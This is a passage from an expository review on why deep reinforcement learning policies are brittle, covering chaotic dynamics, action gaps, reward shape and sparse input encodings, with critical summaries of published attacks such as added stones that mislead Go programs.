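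For each task, they trained three policies with each of three algorithms: SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. TD3 is related to SAC, but its policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on the futures the model predicts. They also ran a controller that did nothing. To estimate the exponents, they took 20 starting states and added a perturbation of 0.0001 along each state dimension. They followed these perturbations for 1,000 steps. Every 10 steps, they shrank the perturbations back and set them at right angles to each other again, because otherwise all of them would have turned towards the direction of fastest growth and become too large to measure.

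All the trained policies scored well above the controller that did nothing. On Pointmass and the two Cartpole tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so a nudged system returned to its old path, while Dreamer V3 had small positive exponents. On the three Walker tasks and Cheetah Run, every algorithm had a positive maximal exponent and a negative sum of exponents, which together indicate chaos. Dreamer V3's maximal exponent on these four tasks ranged from 0.0337 for the Cheetah to 0.1688 for the standing Walker.

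Young and Pugeault took a SAC agent trained to make the Walker walk and shifted the Walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees in either direction, changing nothing else. The runs had clearly diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably. In another test, they varied the size of a single nudge in a fixed direction. The policy did well on average, but some nudges led to much lower total rewards than others of almost the same size.

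With the do-nothing controller, the exponent was zero on every task. Young and Pugeault correctly conclude that the trained networks influence the stability of the system, but doing nothing is a weak baseline for the Walker. A robot that takes no action presumably ends up on the floor, where a small change has little effect. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out that an upright stance is both the most useful posture for a walking robot and the most precarious. They trained agents with a reward for reaching states where small errors would grow quickly if the controller stopped reacting. With this reward alone, the agents learned to stand up. When the team added a reward for forward speed, simulated robots learned to run and hop upright, whereas robots trained only on the speed reward learned to bounce and scoot along the ground.

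Shah and colleagues measured error growth with the controller's reactions switched off, while Young and Pugeault let the policy react to the changed state at every step. A positive exponent with the policy reacting means that it fails to correct the error. But comparing this result with a robot on the floor cannot show how much of the failure comes from the neural network and how much from the difficulty of walking. A hand-designed controller that also walked would have been a better baseline.

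### When the return surface becomes fractal

Two runs can drift apart and still earn the same reward. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, worked out when divergence can carry over to the return. Their condition is

λ > −ln γ

At γ = 0.99, the threshold for λ is 0.01005. If two runs start a distance δ apart, the gap between them at step t is about δ · e^(λt). Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, which is e^(−0.01005t). When λ is below 0.01005, γᵗ shrinks faster than the gap grows, so the discounted differences in reward add up to at most a fixed multiple of δ. Halving δ then halves the limit on how much the return can change.

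When λ is above the threshold, the gap reaches full size after about T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps, and from then on the two runs may earn unrelated rewards. The rest of the episode still carries a weight of γᵀ, which can be rewritten as a power of δ:

γᵀ = δ^α, with α = −ln γ/λ

For λ = 0.1614, α is only 0.062. A starting gap of 0.0001 puts 56 per cent of the discounted return at risk, and a gap ten thousand times smaller puts 32 per cent at risk.

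One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows that a small change can ruin an episode even without chaos. The state is a number between −1 and 1, the policy multiplies it by 1.1 at every step without letting it leave that range, and the penalty per step is its distance from zero. If the system starts at exactly 0, it stays there and incurs no penalty. If it starts at 0.000001 instead, it reaches 1 after 145 steps and stays there, for a total discounted penalty of more than 23 out of a possible 100. The exponent here is ln 1.1, or about 0.095, which is well above the threshold.

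A graph of the return against the starting state or the policy's weights can be *fractal*, meaning that it stays jagged however far one zooms in. Wang and colleagues found this in simulations of the acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, and of the one-legged Hopper. For the Hopper, the curve was nearly straight at a discount factor γ of 0.8, rough at 0.9 and extremely jagged at 0.99. But the policies were networks with random weights, so these experiments do not show how jagged the graph is around a trained policy.

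When the condition holds, the surface can be fractal but doesn't have to be. Wang and colleagues note that with a constant cost, the return is the same whatever the system does. Young and Pugeault's results include a less artificial exception. Dreamer V3's exponents were above 0.01 on all seven tasks, but the exponent for its sequence of rewards was negative on Pointmass and both Cartpole tasks. The cart and pole kept wandering, but within a region where every position earned a high reward. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, the reward exponents were positive for all three algorithms.

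Strictly speaking, the term "fractal" also applies only to episodes that never end. Wang and colleagues point out that if the episode has a fixed length and the physics is smooth, the return is smooth too. But over 1,000 steps, the return can still change so steeply with the starting state that no sensor could tell a good starting state from a bad one, which is what matters for a robot.

Gradient training can work on surfaces this rough because policy-gradient methods add random noise to actions, according to *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024). The noise smooths the surface by averaging the return over neighbouring actions. On a task where the Hopper had to stand, training failed both with too little noise, which leaves the surface jagged, and with too much, which can erase the best policy. Operators often switch the noise off after training,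 so the policy then runs on the unsmoothed surface.

### A penalty on divergence

Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by changing how Dreamer V3 trains. Its learned model is random, so it can predict several different futures from the same state. They had it predict three and added the spread among them to the loss that the policy minimises:

new loss = Dreamer V3 loss + Σₜ [Var(Sₜ) + Var(Hₜ)]

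Sₜ is the set of predicted states at step t, and Hₜ is the corresponding set of the model's internal states. If the Walker's torso is at heights of 1.19, 1.20 and 1.21 in the three predicted futures, the variance is 0.00007 and the penalty is negligible. If the heights are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2, the variance is 0.11, so training steers the policy away from the actions that led there. The penalty does not compute the Lyapunov exponent, and it covers only the next 15 steps. It also depends on the model, which may predict three similar futures that are all wrong.

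The results were mixed. In the table, rewards are out of 1,000. The last column shows how many steps a gap of 0.0001 takes to grow to 1, calculated from the exponents without and with the penalty.

| Task | Reward, plain | Reward, penalty | Exponent, plain | Exponent, penalty | Steps from 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 283 → never |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 370 → 399 |
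| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 618 → 392 |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 55 → 141 |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 57 → 66 |
| Walker Run | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 68 → 83 |
| Cheetah Run | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 273 → 325 |

The exponent fell on six tasks, but only Pointmass became stable. With the penalty, the gap took 9 more steps to reach 1 on Walker Walk, and the exponent rose by more than half on Cartpole Swingup. The averages come from three trained policies per task and the table has no error ranges, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

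Young and Pugeault then added random noise to every observation on all the tasks except Pointmass. The penalised policies did better than plain Dreamer V3 on four of the six tasks and about equally well on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. These gains did not match the changes in exponent. Walker Stand had by far the largest fall in exponent but gained nothing under noise, while Cartpole Swingup improved although its exponent had risen. The penalty may help in some way other than lowering the exponent, such as by keeping the robot in states that are easy to predict. The experiments also included no adversarial attacks, so they do not test the paper's claim that the method makes policies more resilient to them.

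### What one nudge in a simulator cannot show

The exponent describes how a noise-free system responds to one tiny change in its true state. An attack on observations can affect that state only through the policy's actions. If the policy gives the same action for the true and the altered observation, the attack has no effect, however chaotic the system is.

A real robot also receives new disturbances at every step, from its sensors, its motors and the ground. A policy that recovers from an infinitesimal nudge may still fall over when larger ones keep arriving. Conversely, two Walkers whose strides have drifted out of step are far apart by the measure used here, though both may be walking perfectly well. A random nudge may raise the return as easily as lower it, so an attacker who wanted to exploit the chaos would have to predict which nudges do harm. Young and Pugeault suggest that attackers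 could do this but did not test it.

Later work, mostly by the same people, has supported the basic finding. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, describe the exponent as typically positive in many continuous-control environments, and use this to explain why a network that estimates returns falls behind as the policy changes. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, took new measurements with a different method, which estimates the exponents from the derivatives of the dynamics. They used 100 starting states and added a Humanoid robot. Every policy trained with SAC or PPO had a positive exponent, up to 0.2058 for SAC on Humanoid Run. No other group appears to have repeated the measurements.

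The same paper proposes a stronger remedy. Young and Pugeault blame the chaos partly on rewards that leave much of the body unconstrained: the reward for Humanoid Walk, for example, depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed. They run a trained policy from 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest reward as a reference. Then they continue training with a new reward, which is highest when the robot moves from wherever it is to the next point on the reference run:

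new reward = 1/((κ · distance to that point)² + 1)

With κ set to about 2.4, the reward is 1 on the target and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The distance includes every observed quantity, so correcting an error in any of them now raises the reward.

With SAC, this worked far better than the earlier penalty. On Humanoid Walk the exponent fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034. At the lower value, a gap of 0.0001 takes about 2,700 steps to grow to 1 instead of 48, and the episode ends well before then. The average reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940, partly because the robot sometimes fell over under the original policy. On Walker Run the exponent fell from 0.0841 to 0.0106 and the reward from 759 to 735. The robots still walked and ran, so the original policies were much more chaotic than the tasks required, which answers part of the objection about the baseline.

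The paper reports a tenfold reduction for both algorithms, but the gains with PPO were much smaller. On Walker Walk the exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526 while the reward fell from 961 to 904. On the Humanoid tasks PPO had low exponents even before the extra training, around 0.01, but it had earned fewer than 100 points out of 1,000 and had not learned to stand, so a low exponent alone doesn't show that a policy is good. Young and Pugeault did not test the retrained policies with noisy observations or against an attacker, so it is still unknown whether the large reductions with SAC would protect a robot against either.

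## Why do small differences in reward make a policy brittle?

The reward function affects how easily an attack on observations can change an agent's action. It determines the action values, and a value-based policy switches from one action to another where their values cross. Near a crossing, the two values are almost equal, so a small error in either can reverse the choice.

### The action gap

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines the *action gap* as the difference in action value between the best and the second-best action in a state. In the earlier Pong example, "up" is worth 0.80, "stay" 0.78 and "down" −0.60, so the gap is 0.02. If the network estimates "up" 0.011 too low and "stay" 0.011 too high, it picks "stay". It would prefer "down" to "up" only if the two errors added up to more than 1.40. In general, errors of up to e in each value cannot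 change the choice if the gap is larger than 2e.

An altered observation works like an estimation error, because it changes the values that the network outputs. The choice cannot flip as long as

ε < gap / K

where K is the fastest rate at which the gap can shrink as the input changes. *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (2021) builds a robustness score, CLEVER-Q, on a bound of this kind, taking the smallest result over all the competing actions. In the earlier linear example, 28,224 weights of size 0.01 give K = 282. A gap of 0.1 then withstands any change of up to 0.00035 per pixel, and a gap of 0.01 withstands a tenth of that. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't help, since it multiplies both the gap and K by ten.

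The gaps in value between actions are often small because each decision lasts only a moment. Bellemare and colleagues trained a policy to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal a kilometre away. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride took at least 50,000 steps. Steering the wrong way for one step barely lowers the action value, because the policy can correct the error on the next step.

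Their remedy was a new learning rule that values an action that leaves the state unchanged as if the agent will repeat it instead of switching to the best one. This lowers the values of the worse actions without changing the best policy. On the bicycle, policies computed with the new rule stayed upright and reached the goal after fewer rounds of computation. That test involved errors from storing values on a coarse grid, so it doesn't show that wider gaps protect against altered observations.

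### When actions tie

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, examines what happens when the gap is zero. Suppose m actions tie for best in some state, and the policy picks each with probability 1/m. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make one of them the only best action. The policy then picks it every time, and the total variation distance between the old and new policies in that state is

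(m − 1)/m

With four tied actions, the probabilities go from 0.25 each to 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the distance is (0.75 + 3 × 0.25)/2 = 0.75. The jump is the same however small the reward change is, so the map from reward to policy is discontinuous.

The proof works backwards from the action values:

1. Take the optimal action values Q and add a tiny amount η to the value of one tied action.
2. Find the reward for which these new values are optimal. Rearranging the rule for optimal values gives R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (expected value of the best next action).
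3. The first term has changed by at most η and the second by at most γη, so the new reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)η.
4. However small η is, the chosen action is now the only best one.

An arbitrarily small change in reward can change the optimal policy only if two actions are exactly tied. If the best action leads by a gap g, changing every reward by up to δ moves each action value by at most δ/(1 − γ), which guarantees that the action stays best while δ is below g(1 − γ)/2. For g = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, that limit is only 0.0001. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) observe that in practice the optimal policy usually changes smoothly with the reward, with occasional abrupt jumps. They did not measure how often the jumps occur.

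Xu's theorem also concerns policies retrained on a new reward, whereas an attacker who alters observations changes neither the reward nor the weights. Both problems arise from picking the largest of several nearly equal numbers.

*Entropy regularisation* removes the jump by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. Xu proves that the total variation distance is then at most the reward change divided by 2α(1 − γ). One step of that proof also applies to altered observations. If no action value moves by more than 0.01 and α is 0.1, the distance is at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The drawback is that the policy often chooses slightly worse actions. At that temperature, the Pong policy would choose "stay" 45 per cent of the time although "up" is slightly better, but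 it would choose "down" less than once in a million steps.

### Xu's claims about language models

Xu focuses mainly on language models, where the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, every text that reaches the right answer earns the same reward, so ties are common. Xu argues that a slight bonus for format or brevity can therefore change a model's style abruptly, and that a model may ignore instructions because the reward does not cover them.

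The ties follow from the theory, but the evidence that they cause such jumps in real models is weak. Xu mostly reinterprets other people's experiments. In one, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for mathematical reasoning. Its share of correct answers rose from 13.6 to 28.4 per cent, while the share of responses that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 per cent. This is consistent with a reward that leaves out instruction-following, but it doesn't show that a tiny change in reward caused a jump.

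Xu's own experiment comes closer to testing this. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on three kinds of prompts, each with its own reward model, a network that scores responses. A second model, trained the same way except for a "slight" modification to the safety reward model, had widely different results on safety and human-value benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also had a large effect. Xu doesn't report how much the modification changed the rewards, so it may not have been small, and because the experiment compared single trained models, some of the differences could be due to chance variation between runs. Language models also normally choose tokens at random from smooth probabilities, and Xu's second theorem rules out a jump in that case.

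### What does a flip cost?

Policies that behave very differently can earn almost the same return. If every reward changes by at most δ, the optimal return changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), because the discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). For δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1, on a scale where returns can reach 100. Under the old reward, a policy that is optimal for the new reward earns at most 0.2 less than the best possible return, which is twice the bound.

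Bellemare and colleagues illustrate the action gap with an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake. Eating earns 1 point but has a 50% chance of putting the agent in a bad state permanently. In one version of the example, eating once is worth −0.01 and abstaining is worth 0. An estimation error slightly above 0.01 then makes the agent eat at every opportunity, which is the worst available policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that policy is worth only 0.02 points less than always abstaining.

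The same reasoning limits what an attacker gains from near-ties. If each flip lowers the action value by at most 0.02, flipping the choice at every step reduces the return by at most 0.02/(1 − γ) = 2 points. An attack that drove a Pong agent from the highest score to the lowest must therefore also have flipped choices where the right action matters a great deal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that policies fail on slightly altered screens mostly because the network's learned action values for those screens are wrong. The altered screen and the true one usually have the same best action, and they calculate that exceptions are very rare in complex tasks. If so, a policy with exact action values would withstand most small attacks. The argument assumes that the attacker can change the input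 only slightly, and it fails in the grid world of Zhang and colleagues, where a shift of one cell often changes the best action.

Switching between actions of nearly equal value can still do serious harm when the stated reward omits something that matters. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues was trained on a reward that ignored the size of a gain in score. Under that reward, an action that scores 10 points is equal to one that scores 400 at the same moment, if both lead to equally good positions. Choosing the first instead of the second leaves the training reward unchanged but lowers the game score by 390 points.

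### Walking beside a cliff

Flips also lose a lot of reward when a steep penalty lies beside the best path. The standard example is the cliff walk from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall.

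The shortest route goes up one row, 11 cells right along the edge and down one, which takes 13 steps. The safest route follows the top row and takes 3 + 11 + 3 = 17. If p is the chance per episode that a misperception sends the agent over the edge, the short route is worse on average when

13 + 100p > 17, that is, p > 0.04

The threshold stays close to 4 per cent whether a fall ends the episode or sends the agent back to the start. Ten moves on the short route begin directly above the cliff, so a 0.4 per cent chance of a fatal error at each is enough to reach that threshold. The route along the second row from the top takes 15 steps, and a single wrong move there isn't fatal. If two errors in a row almost never happen, this route scores better than the short one once p exceeds about 2 per cent. An attacker who can choose when an error happens needs only one to lower the score from −13 to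 below −100.

The action gap does not show this. On the edge, the second-best move takes two extra steps, so the gap is 2 points, but the worst move loses more than 100 points.

The grid also shows how the way a policy breaks ties can affect its robustness without changing its score. In the two upper rows, "right" and "down" tie in every column except the last, because both lead to the goal in the same number of steps. Two optimal policies that differ only in how they break these ties both walk along the edge and score −13. If the agent misreads its position as one row higher while walking along the edge, a policy that chooses "right" in that higher row carries on safely, but one that chooses "down" falls. A bonus of a millionth of a point for either move could determine which of the two policies training produces.

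*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2019) tested a continuous version in which the agent walks along a line and receives its position as reward at each step. The cliff lies somewhere between 1 and 2, usually nearer 2, and a fall loses 5,000 points. Stopping at 1.1 instead of 1 adds 0.1 points per step, but the 1 per cent chance that the cliff comes before 1.1 means an average loss of 50 points from falls. Ordinary training did worse than a method that made nearby cliffs more common in training. In a second test, on a simulated Ant, speeds above 2 carried a 5 per cent chance of damage and a large penalty if it occurred. Damage was so rare in the training data that the ordinarily trained policy learned to exceed that speed, and its average return then dropped. Both tests varied the environment and left the observations intact.

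Some designers keep safety out of the reward and impose a separate limit on expected cost, such as the number of collisions. Liu, Guo and colleagues prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) that if breaking the limit would earn more reward, the optimal policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit. Any perturbation that raises this cost then breaks the limit.

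An attacker can therefore do harm by *raising* the reward. Any policy that earns more than the best permitted one must exceed the limit, so an attack that raises the reward that far makes the agent unsafe. Someone who monitors only the reward will notice nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues report that this attack worked well in their experiments, whereas attacks designed to lower the reward did not always cause violations.

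They also conclude from a bound on the extra cost that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. But at γ = 0.99, the term for that distance makes up at most 1 per cent of the bound, so the cliff arithmetic is a better argument for the same advice.

### Thresholds and distant goals

A threshold in the reward also creates a sharp drop. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step while its torso is at least 1.2 metres high, minus a small penalty for energy, and standing taller uses slightly more energy. The best policy holds the torso at exactly 1.2 metres, where a sensor error of one centimetre can lose the whole point. If the reward fell evenly from 1 at 1.2 metres to 0 at 0.8, the same error would lose only 0.025 points. Away from the threshold, the reward varies with height only through the small energy penalty, so the action gaps are tiny.

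If the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before then, the gaps between action values shrink with distance from the goal. A step in the wrong direction usually wastes two steps, one out and one back. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this lowers the action value by 0.017 when the goal is 15 steps away, by 0.0027 at 200 steps and by 0.00013 at 500. Far from the goal, ordinary estimation errors can easily be larger than the gap. Each wrong step causes only a short delay, but an attacker who keeps causing them can stop the agent from ever arriving.

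A penalty of 1 per step does not solve this under the same discount, because the gaps between the returns of different actions shrink with distance from the goal at the same rate. Without discounting, a two-step detour lowers the return by 2 at any distance under the step penalty, whereas a goal-only reward gives the same return to every action that still leads to the goal.

### Few experiments vary the reward

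Very few experiments train agents on differently shaped rewards and then alter their inputs. One reason may be that an agent needs the reward function only during training, which is why the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) leaves reward changes out of its account of robustness during deployment.

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is one of the few such studies. It compared agents trained with and without *reward shaping*, which adds reward for intermediate progress. The agents' reward came from a small automaton that tracks progress through a task. Under random false readings, shaping made no significant difference to how often the agents failed in two test environments, though in one it limited how much the attack slowed them down. The comparison had little room to show a benefit. In one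 set of results, agents failed in only 2.67 per cent of episodes even at a noise level of 30 per cent.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from the most common kind of shaping. It gives each state a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. When discounted and summed over an episode, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s) at the starting state, which is the same for every action. The shaping can speed up learning, but it doesn't change any true action gap.

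Other experiments change the reward but not the inputs. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored trained policies under rewards that differed from the original, and returns dropped most sharply on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studied an attacker who alters rewards during training to steer the agent towards a chosen policy. In some environments the attacker needed smaller and smaller changes as training went on, while in others it kept making large changes and still failed. Sensitivity to the reward therefore varies considerably between tasks.

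Young and Pugeault's reference-run reward is still the clearest sign that reward shape matters, although they tried it only with unaltered observations. A direct test would be to train the same network on several rewards that share a best policy but differ in their action gaps, and then attack each trained policy with the same budget.

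## Do sparse state encodings make policies brittle?

The reward determines how close the action values are to each other, and the input format affects how easily a change in the input can alter their ranking. One explanation for brittle policies is that they use *sparse encodings*, input formats in which most of the numbers are zero in any one state. A driving agent might receive the road surface as three indicators, with (1, 0, 0) for dry, (0, 1, 0) for wet and (0, 0, 1) for icy. Programs that play Go receive the board as grids of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a player has a stone.

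Researchers also use "sparse" for two other things. State coverage is sparse when training covered only a small part of the possible observations. A network is sparse when few of its units are active at once or when most of its connections are missing. Any of the three kinds of sparsity can occur without the others. A robot arm with ten joint readings has a dense input, but it may have been trained in only one corner of its workspace, and its network may be dense or sparse. The claim that sparsity makes policies brittle is therefore three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

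### Indicators that stay off in training

A unit in the first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on if it is positive. After each training example, the weight on input i changes by

Δwᵢ = −η · g · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input, g is the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's sum, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. With η = 0.01 and g = −0.5, an input of 1 raises its weight by 0.005, and an input of 0 leaves its weight unchanged. If the road is never icy in training, the "icy" weights keep their random initial values. When the agent meets its first icy road, one of these random weights replaces the trained "dry" weight in the sum of every first-layer unit.

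The effect of turning on an untrained indicator depends on the number of inputs, d. A common scheme draws the starting weights at random with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Suppose the network has one hidden layer of m units with output weights of ±1/√m, and half the units are active. Turning on one untrained indicator then shifts the output by a random amount with a standard deviation of √(1/(2d)), which is 0.16 for 20 inputs. If the output is the score for "brake" minus the score for "accelerate" and equals 0.1, this shift has about a one in four chance of reversing the decision. With 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is only 0.022 and the chance is about 4 in a million. But an attacker who could turn on the 50 most harmful of 500 untrained indicators in that larger network would shift the output by about 2, compared with about 0.16 for 50 picked at random.

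Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general version of this for classifiers of the same design. If the training data never vary along ℓ of the d input directions, and k units are active, then with high probability the output's slope in those directions is at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

With 500 unused inputs out of 1,000 and half the units active, that is 0.35. They also proved that a small change in the unused directions can reverse the output, and that the same change works on many input vectors. This second result requires far more unused inputs than hidden units. With 50,000 inputs and 64 hidden units, more than 38,000 inputs would have to be unused.

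The proof assumes labelled data and a network in which only the first layer learns, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. But the weights follow the same update rule in reinforcement learning, so a policy must also have untrained weights for any indicator that stayed off during training. The proof cannot show how often these untrained weights cause failures in practice.

Melamed and colleagues found two remedies, which are to start with smaller weights and to penalise large ones. The penalty shrinks every weight a little at each update, including those that receive no gradient. If it multiplies a weight by 0.9999 each time, an untrained weight falls to 0.7 per cent of its starting size after 50,000 updates. Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022) report in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that deep reinforcement learning systems seldom use such a penalty. Neither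 remedy teaches the agent to drive on ice. With the "icy" weights near zero, the network responds to an icy road much as it would to a road with no surface type, which makes its behaviour less random but not necessarily safe.

The argument applies to any direction in which the training data never varied, whether or not the inputs are mostly zeros. CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers per image, few of them zero. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 216 directions account for 95 per cent of its variation, so the images vary little in most directions. A sparse encoding does make it more likely that an input never varies at all during training. A temperature reading nearly always varies a little, so training adjusts its weight, but a category that comes up on average once in a million steps has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a million steps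 of training.

### The smallest change is a whole flip

A valid change to a 0/1 indicator always has size 1, so a test with a budget of ε = 0.15, as in many robot experiments, allows no change of category. A driving policy could pass such a test and still let the car skid off the road when a faulty sensor reports "dry" instead of "icy".

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) studies policies whose inputs are all integers, so the attack budgets are whole numbers too. In its smallest example, the agent moves among five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and its policy never takes it to position 2, but an attacker can guarantee that it goes there by reporting position 1 as position 2. To find the worst case, the method lists, for every reachable state, all the actions the policy would take on any permitted false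 reading. A model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities in such systems, then finds the most harmful combination. The search covers every permitted change to the chosen input, but it is feasible only when there are few enough reachable states to list.

Small perturbations matter when an attacker can write directly to the network's input. Such an attacker can set the "icy" indicator to 0.1, a value the encoding never produces, and the effects of many such changes can add up across unused indicators. But the defender can remove any change below 0.5 by rounding each indicator to 0 or 1 before the network receives it, so a sparse encoding is easier to protect against small perturbations than a dense one.

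*On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) bounds how much return an attack can take from a policy whose inputs are rounded. If the policy changes smoothly with its input, the loss is at most a constant times the largest distance between the true and altered inputs after rounding. If both round to the same values, that distance is zero and the attack has no effect.

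Rounding removes small changes less reliably when the inputs are ordinary sensor readings. Suppose the allowed values are 0.5 apart and the attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1. About 40 per cent of readings lie close enough to a boundary for the attacker to push them across, which turns a change of 0.1 or less into one of 0.5. HalfCheetah has 17 inputs, so the chance that none is this close to a boundary is about 1 in 6,000, if the readings are independent and spread evenly. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) replaces each input number with the nearest entry in a list learned for that input, and trains the agent on the result. Luu and colleagues report that this learned rounding defended simulated robots against several attacks. Coarse inputs can therefore help in practice even where the bound guarantees little.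 Rounding cannot undo a complete flip, because the flipped value is already a valid input.

### Pointless stones on a Go board

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested complete flips on Go programs. These programs learn by playing against themselves. A network estimates the current player's chance of winning and gives each possible move a probability. A tree search then simulates continuations from the current position, concentrating on the moves the network rates highly.

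The attack adds one or two "meaningless" stones to a position from a recorded game. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay inside territory that one player already controlled and changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with a pass. These estimates came from the *examiner*, which was KataGo, the strongest of the four programs, running 800 simulations per move. The attack succeeded if the program under attack had judged the original position correctly but, with the extra stones, was wrong about the chance of winning by at least 0.5 or chose a move that lowered it by at least 0.5.

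Gradients are of little use here, because an attacker can't add a hundredth of a stone. There are also about 600,000 altered boards to consider per game, and running the examiner on all of them would take too long. Lan and colleagues reduced the work as follows:

1. Work backwards from the end of the game. A stone that would gain something late in the game would usually have gained something earlier too, so the search can skip it in all earlier positions.
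2. Add each remaining stone, or a black and a white one together, and run the target program on the altered board.
3. To find wrong estimates, discard the board unless the target's estimate differs from the examiner's estimate for the *original* position by at least 0.4. This removes more than 99 per cent of the boards without running the examiner again.
4. Run the examiner on the rest to confirm the mistake.

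This was usually more than a hundred times faster than checking every board with the examiner. With up to two added stones and no tree search, the attack produced a wrong estimate in 98 to 100 per cent of games and a losing move in 92 to 97 per cent, depending on the program. The next table shows the percentage of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which the attack succeeded against KataGo.

| Simulations per move | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, up to two | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two |
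|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 | 84 | 89 | 79 | 100 |
| 50 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 68 |

A small amount of search barely helps, because it mostly explores the moves the misled network rates highly. With 50 simulations, the attack still made KataGo play a losing move in 13 of the 19 games. In one of them, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead of capturing a large white group, a mistake amateurs could see.

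Three amateur players checked a random sample of 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them, and they accepted the rest after more thought. When they were told the original best move, they could confirm every mistake made by a network alone, but only 70 per cent of those made by programs that used search.

The percentages are the share of games with at least one vulnerable position. The attack tried an average of about 128,000 altered boards per game to make KataGo's network choose a losing move, so a pointless stone placed at random would rarely cause such a mistake. Lan and colleagues also had no way to steer a real game into the positions they found, unlike the later opponents that beat KataGo over whole games.

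Untrained indicators are an unlikely cause here, even though the inputs are sparse. The networks are convolutional, so their early layers use the same weights at every point on the board, and in self-play every point will have held stones of both colours many times. The combination of a normal late-game position and a pointless stone as the latest move was rare in training. Lan and colleagues found that the programs relied too heavily on the latest move. When they averaged KataGo's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent moves, the attack's success rate at inducing losing moves fell from 84 to 58 per cent with one added stone and from 100 to 89 per cent with up to two. The averaging changed neither the weights nor the stones on the board, so at least part of the weakness came from how the network used the order of moves.

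### A figure that cannot touch the robot

If thin coverage is the problem, policies with dense inputs should fail in the same way. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) provides such a case. A simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart. It earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 points per step, for up to 500 steps. A simulated human moves on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot receives about a dozen numbers: the positions of the robot, the human, the boxes and the cart, and how many boxes the robot and the human are each holding. These numbers are exact, and the human's position doesn't affect the task.

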